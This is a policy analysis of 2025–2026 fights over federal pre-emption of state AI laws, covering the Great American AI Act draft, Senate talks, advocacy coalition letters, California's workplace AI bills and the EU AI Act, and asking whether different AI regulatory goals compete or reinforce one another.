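*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that Republicans were circulating new pre-emption language and considering adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) surveyed its members and announced that a supermajority opposed the plan, citing faulty face recognition, deepfakes and chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Congress left the language out in December. Within days, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

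The threat of a ban also gave supporters of different state bills a common deadline. According to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations*, New York Democrats cited the threat when they promoted measures against algorithmic discrimination, catastrophic harm and chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals.

### Audits in exchange for pre-emption

In June 2026 supporters of pre-emption offered much more when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Large frontier developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and could pay up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable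 and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of property damage. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that leading laboratories would face an audit every six months.

In return, states would lose, for three years, the power to regulate the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use or deploy them. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version.

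The sponsors also tried to attract supporters of other goals. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft included text from several bipartisan bills on fraud, whistleblowers, cybersecurity, workforce training and energy use in data centres. It did combine several goals, although it offered workers mostly training and included little on competition.

Safety groups had the most to gain, since federal audits were one of their main demands, but several rejected the bargain. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the ban on state laws, partly because states had done more to protect children and consumers.

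On 18 June, more than 130 organisations convened by the progressive group Demand Progress (2026) asked congressional leaders to reject the draft. The signatories included unions such as the Service Employees International Union and the Communications Workers of America, anti-monopoly groups such as the Open Markets Institute, consumer and child-safety groups, musicians, and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their letter, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, makes three main arguments.

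The first concerns the line between development and deployment. If a state bans chatbots from explaining how to build a biological weapon, the company has to comply largely by changing how it trains the model. So a developer could describe almost any rule about a model's behaviour as a rule about development. The signatories applied the same reasoning to biased lending and child sexual abuse material.

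They also feared the cost of going to court to settle what the law meant. An attorney general with a small budget might drop a good case rather than spend years litigating against some of the world's richest companies. Pre-emption could then weaken laws that a judge would eventually have upheld.

Finally, they agreed that the draft contained useful proposals, including stronger powers for CAISI over audits, but saw no reason to accept a ban on state laws in exchange, because Congress could pass the proposals separately. Congress has the legal power to do that, but it is harder to say whether it would, since some Republicans were interested in federal rules mainly as a way to replace state ones.

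Suppose a safety group values the federal audits at 2 units a year and the state laws that pre-emption would block at 5. Over three years of pre-emption the group would lose 15 units, which the audits would take seven and a half years to make up. If Congress extended pre-emption for another three years, the audits would take fifteen years. A union that cares only about workplace rules gains nothing from the audits and should refuse the deal however short the pre-emption is. If the safety group expects states to pass few useful laws, worth say 1 unit a year, the deal benefits it from the first year.

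LawAI, a research group, considered the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but thought Congress should not pass it as it stood. It believed a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

The safety groups' refusal is evidence against the suspicion that they would give up everyone else's goals to get rules on catastrophe. But they were also protecting their own interests, because pre-emption would have displaced the state safety laws they had just won. A better test would be whether they would refuse strong federal safety rules that pre-empted only state labour laws.

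In July the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), which represents more than 240 organisations, and other groups asked a commission of House Democrats to support mandatory bias testing and liability for practices that harm a protected group, even unintentionally. They also asked it to oppose any pre-emption.

The draft also lacked a secure majority among Republicans. The Miami Herald reported that the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, favoured pre-emption but would look to another committee for a bill. On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it covers transparency, independent audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk, and aims to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards.

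### The Senate draft and the September letter

By September, supporters of pre-emption again had to concede more to get it. Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, meaning that they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The bill would again override state AI laws. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models, but the negotiators had not settled who would run the tests.

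In fifteen months, Cruz had moved from asking states to drop their AI laws in exchange for a share of a broadband fund to discussing a federal power to stop a product. Repeated defeats may have forced supporters of pre-emption to offer more. The summer's accidents with AI agents explain the change at least as well, since they made a power to block models look reasonable to senators who would once have dismissed it.

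The talks also include a rare visible case of AI goals competing for a committee's time. Cruz had cancelled a session to vote on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Here, work on a present harm displaced work on rules for advanced AI. But Cruz, as chairman, may have had private reasons for cancelling, and he said in September that the committee might schedule another session.

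On 16 September, 20 organisations wrote to Senate leaders with joint demands. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), brought together safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and critics of corporate power such as the Tech Oversight Project. They asked for three things:

- binding safety standards for advanced AI, set by the government and not by companies
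- mandatory and independent audits of the most advanced models
- a federal minimum that states could exceed

Groups that mainly work on consumer protection, children or families signed a statement that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The letter gives less space to their own priorities, saying that whistleblower protections and safety rules for children's chatbots deserve attention but leaving them out of the minimum. In exchange, these groups got safety organisations to defend the states' right to go further, which protects state laws on every goal. The signatories may not have seen this as an exchange, and a consumer group may simply have come to fear catastrophe that summer.

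No union signed, and the demands did not mention jobs or competition. Eight of the 20 organisations that signed had also signed the letter against the June draft, as had many unions. The unions' absence does not prove that they disagreed, because whoever organises a letter decides whom to ask and how long to wait. Labour groups also had their own letter. In the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the AFL-CIO's technology institute and others urged Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter had gone to Congress. This required little of the institute, but it was public support for a goal that was not its own.

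A week later, attorneys general from about two dozen states asked Congress for comprehensive federal regulation. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026) reports that they wanted federal oversight of safety tests and international cooperation on the pace of development. So state officials who enforce their own AI laws were willing to have federal rules as well, which undermines the claim that opponents of pre-emption simply oppose national standards.

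### Elections and the new Congress

Advocates also tried to change who would vote on the legislation. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), supports pre-emption. In Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), the group and 13 other organisations concerned with child safety, disability rights, technology companies and AI safety urged several Democrats in Congress to reject Leading the Future's endorsement.

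Progressive groups made demands of candidates in October. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that Guardrails Action threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who would not commit to safety regulations. The groups offered candidates no concession in return. A threat like this can unite groups that rank the goals differently, but only if they agree on what counts as breaking the commitment.

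In November Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Since the question combined the two, we cannot tell how many of these voters were thinking about safety tests and how many about electricity bills.

Several Democrats then presented the goals as one programme. In a letter released by his office (2026), Senator John Hickenlooper asked the candidates for majority leader to commit to "affordability, accountability, and AI safety". He called for outside evaluators, rules to hold AI companies accountable and a look at how to promote competition and open-source AI. He also suggested considering a ban on AI that improves itself without human control. He worried that AI is taking away young people's first jobs, but listed no measure to protect them.

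Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, replied with his own plan. According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026), it includes independent evaluations and liability for developers. It also asks the Senate to consider the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would stop the largest online platforms from favouring their own products. Hickenlooper and Van Hollen both want a new committee on AI, but Hickenlooper's would be in the Senate and Van Hollen's would be shared with the House. A dedicated committee would give AI bills more time for hearings, though not more time on the Senate floor.

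These plans are promises made during a leadership contest. The new Congress meets in January, and Trump can veto whatever it passes. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold up to 56 Senate seats. They would then need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need two thirds of the House and, if every senator votes, 67 votes in the Senate, including at least eleven Republicans. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees this as an opportunity for light regulation. Others may conclude that a long list of goals will have to shrink, or that Republicans will again ask for pre-emption in exchange for their votes.

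### California's workplace laws

On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed a group of union-sponsored bills on AI at work. Each was a separate bill with its own author and vote. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists five. SB 947 prohibits leaving firing decisions to AI, SB 951 covers layoff notices, and AB 1883 covers predicting workers' emotions. AB 1331 bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, and AB 1979 keeps licensed health professionals, not AI, in charge of clinical decisions.

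The federation sponsored the first four, three of them with the Teamsters, and the California Nurses Association sponsored the last. Other unions had won narrower laws earlier that month. One prevents the state university system from replacing its faculty with AI, and another gives customers the right to reach a human representative within 15 minutes.

SB 947 succeeds SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in 2025. Because the bills were separate, the veto did not affect the others, and the unions could revise SB 7 and bring it back. They also backed AB 1776, which gives the state more power against monopolies that push down wages. These unions saw competition policy as a way to protect workers, so they could pursue both goals in one campaign without making a deal with antitrust lawyers.

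California passed a law on catastrophic risk in one year and several on labour in the next. This is some evidence that safety laws don't use up a legislature's willingness to regulate AI. But passing the labour laws took strong unions, which by the federation's account had to overcome a large lobbying campaign.

### One European law whose parts fared differently

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines many goals in a single law. It bans a few practices, such as some systems that score people's social behaviour, and places strict duties on high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants or decides who gets credit. Developers of general-purpose models must publish information about their training data, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control.

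Each part of the Act had different supporters. Civil rights groups wanted the bans, and unions and consumer groups wanted protection from high-risk systems. Many safety advocates wanted rules for general-purpose models, which the European Parliament added after ChatGPT appeared. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models in late 2023, and negotiators settled on lighter duties for most models and heavier ones for the most capable. European trade unions also wanted a separate law on AI at work, because they thought the Act gave workers too little.

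The EU dealt with liability in separate laws. It adopted the revised Product Liability Directive, but in 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Because the proposals were separate, the first survived the failure of the second.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. National Law Review reports that the amendment postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The first group had been due to comply in August 2026, so job applicants and borrowers lost 16 months of protection. The delay did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.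 The European Commission announced that the ban had taken effect on 2 December 2026.

Protection against biased hiring was delayed while the rules on powerful models stayed in place. Late technical standards for the high-risk duties and companies' complaints about the cost are more likely reasons than distraction. The nudification ban, which also protects people from a present harm, was easier to adopt because lawmakers could describe the forbidden product in a sentence, victims were easy to identify, and few respectable companies wanted to defend it.

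### Blocking a law and passing one

The broadest American coalitions formed to block proposals. Opponents of a bill can reject the same text for opposite reasons, as musicians, unions and conservative governors did in 2025. But supporters of a new law have to agree on what it will require, and they may lose a member with each clause they add.

Legislative procedure also favours a bill's opponents, who need to win at only one stage. Suppose a bill must pass five stages (a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, then the president) and has a 70% chance at each. Its chance of becoming law is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The defeats of pre-emption are therefore weaker evidence of the coalition's strength than they seem, and AI companies have the same advantage when they oppose safety rules.

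Blocking legislation can also leave each coalition member with less than it wants. After the 2025 vote, states could still regulate AI, but nobody had gained a federal audit, a right to sue or protection at work. The September letter combined a defence of state laws with demands for new federal rules. Far fewer organisations signed it than the June letter, and it left out the subjects its signatories would have found hardest to agree on.

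### Bundles and separate bills

A bundle gives each group a reason to support the whole, but it also ties all the goals to the same outcome.

| Law or proposal | Form | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2023 | Many goals together | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | Mainly catastrophic risk | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Mainly catastrophic risk, with weaker duties | Law since 2025 |
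| Great American AI Act | Many goals, with pre-emption | No law; a narrower bill followed |
| California's workplace bills | Separate bills | Signed in September 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Many goals together | In force, but with some duties delayed |

Separate bills did better in the United States, but this may be because they were modest as much as because they were separate. The pattern seems similar in Congress, which in 2025 passed the Take It Down Act, which Cruz wrote. The act forces websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. Lawfare called it the only major AI bill to pass Congress since ChatGPT's release. A related bill, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, passed the Senate in January 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). A bill against deceptive AI content in elections had not advanced past introduction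 by June.

A narrow bill needs a popular subject or a powerful sponsor, and some goals have neither. California's unions could push several bills through in one month, but a small group that wants better bias testing may need to add it to someone else's package. A package can also survive when one part is delayed, as most of the EU's law did. Biden's order also combined several goals, but his successor revoked all of it with a signature. How easily an opponent can undo a measure may matter more than how many goals it covers.

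Bundles that help one group and harm another are the worst for a broad coalition. Adding a training programme to the Obernolte–Trahan draft did not compensate a union for state labour rules it might lose. Supporters of different goals would do better to ask for clauses that preserve one another's laws, such as a federal minimum or a statement that victims can still sue.

### How much the cases can prove

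Nobody can show from these cases that cooperation caused a particular result. Newsom might have signed the workplace bills without any earlier safety law, and the Senate might have rejected the moratorium if governors had been its only opponents. The cases also influenced one another. The drafters of SB 53 learned from the veto of SB 1047, and the groups that opposed pre-emption in June 2026 had gained experience from opposing it twice in 2025.

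Opponents of pre-emption won in July 2025 and December 2025, and the June 2026 draft did not become law. Even counted as three wins out of three, these results are weak evidence of how often opponents succeed. If the contests were independent, three wins would still be reasonably consistent with a true success rate of only 37%, which would produce three straight wins about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The evidence is weaker still because many of the same people fought over much the same proposal, so the contests were not independent.

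The cases we can see are also a biased sample. If talk of extinction keeps a wage-theft bill from being drafted, there is no vote or veto to study. A history of famous bills will therefore tend to miss the harm that the distraction claim predicts. It may also miss private cooperation, such as a safety group persuading a legislator to keep a labour clause.

These cases are evidence against the claim that one goal can advance only at the expense of the others. If that were true, an American state could not pass safety and labour laws within a year of each other, and safety groups would not sometimes refuse audits that come with a ban on state laws. The cases do not establish how often progress on one goal helps another, or whether the same effort would have achieved more if used differently.

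Comparing state legislatures would be a better way to find out. MeriTalk cites a count of about 100 AI-related laws that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025. A researcher could record the goal of each bill, including those that never got a hearing, and check whether states that took up catastrophic risk later did less about consumers and workers than similar states. Only California, New York and Illinois have frontier laws, and all three are large states run by Democrats, so it would take several more years to collect enough cases.
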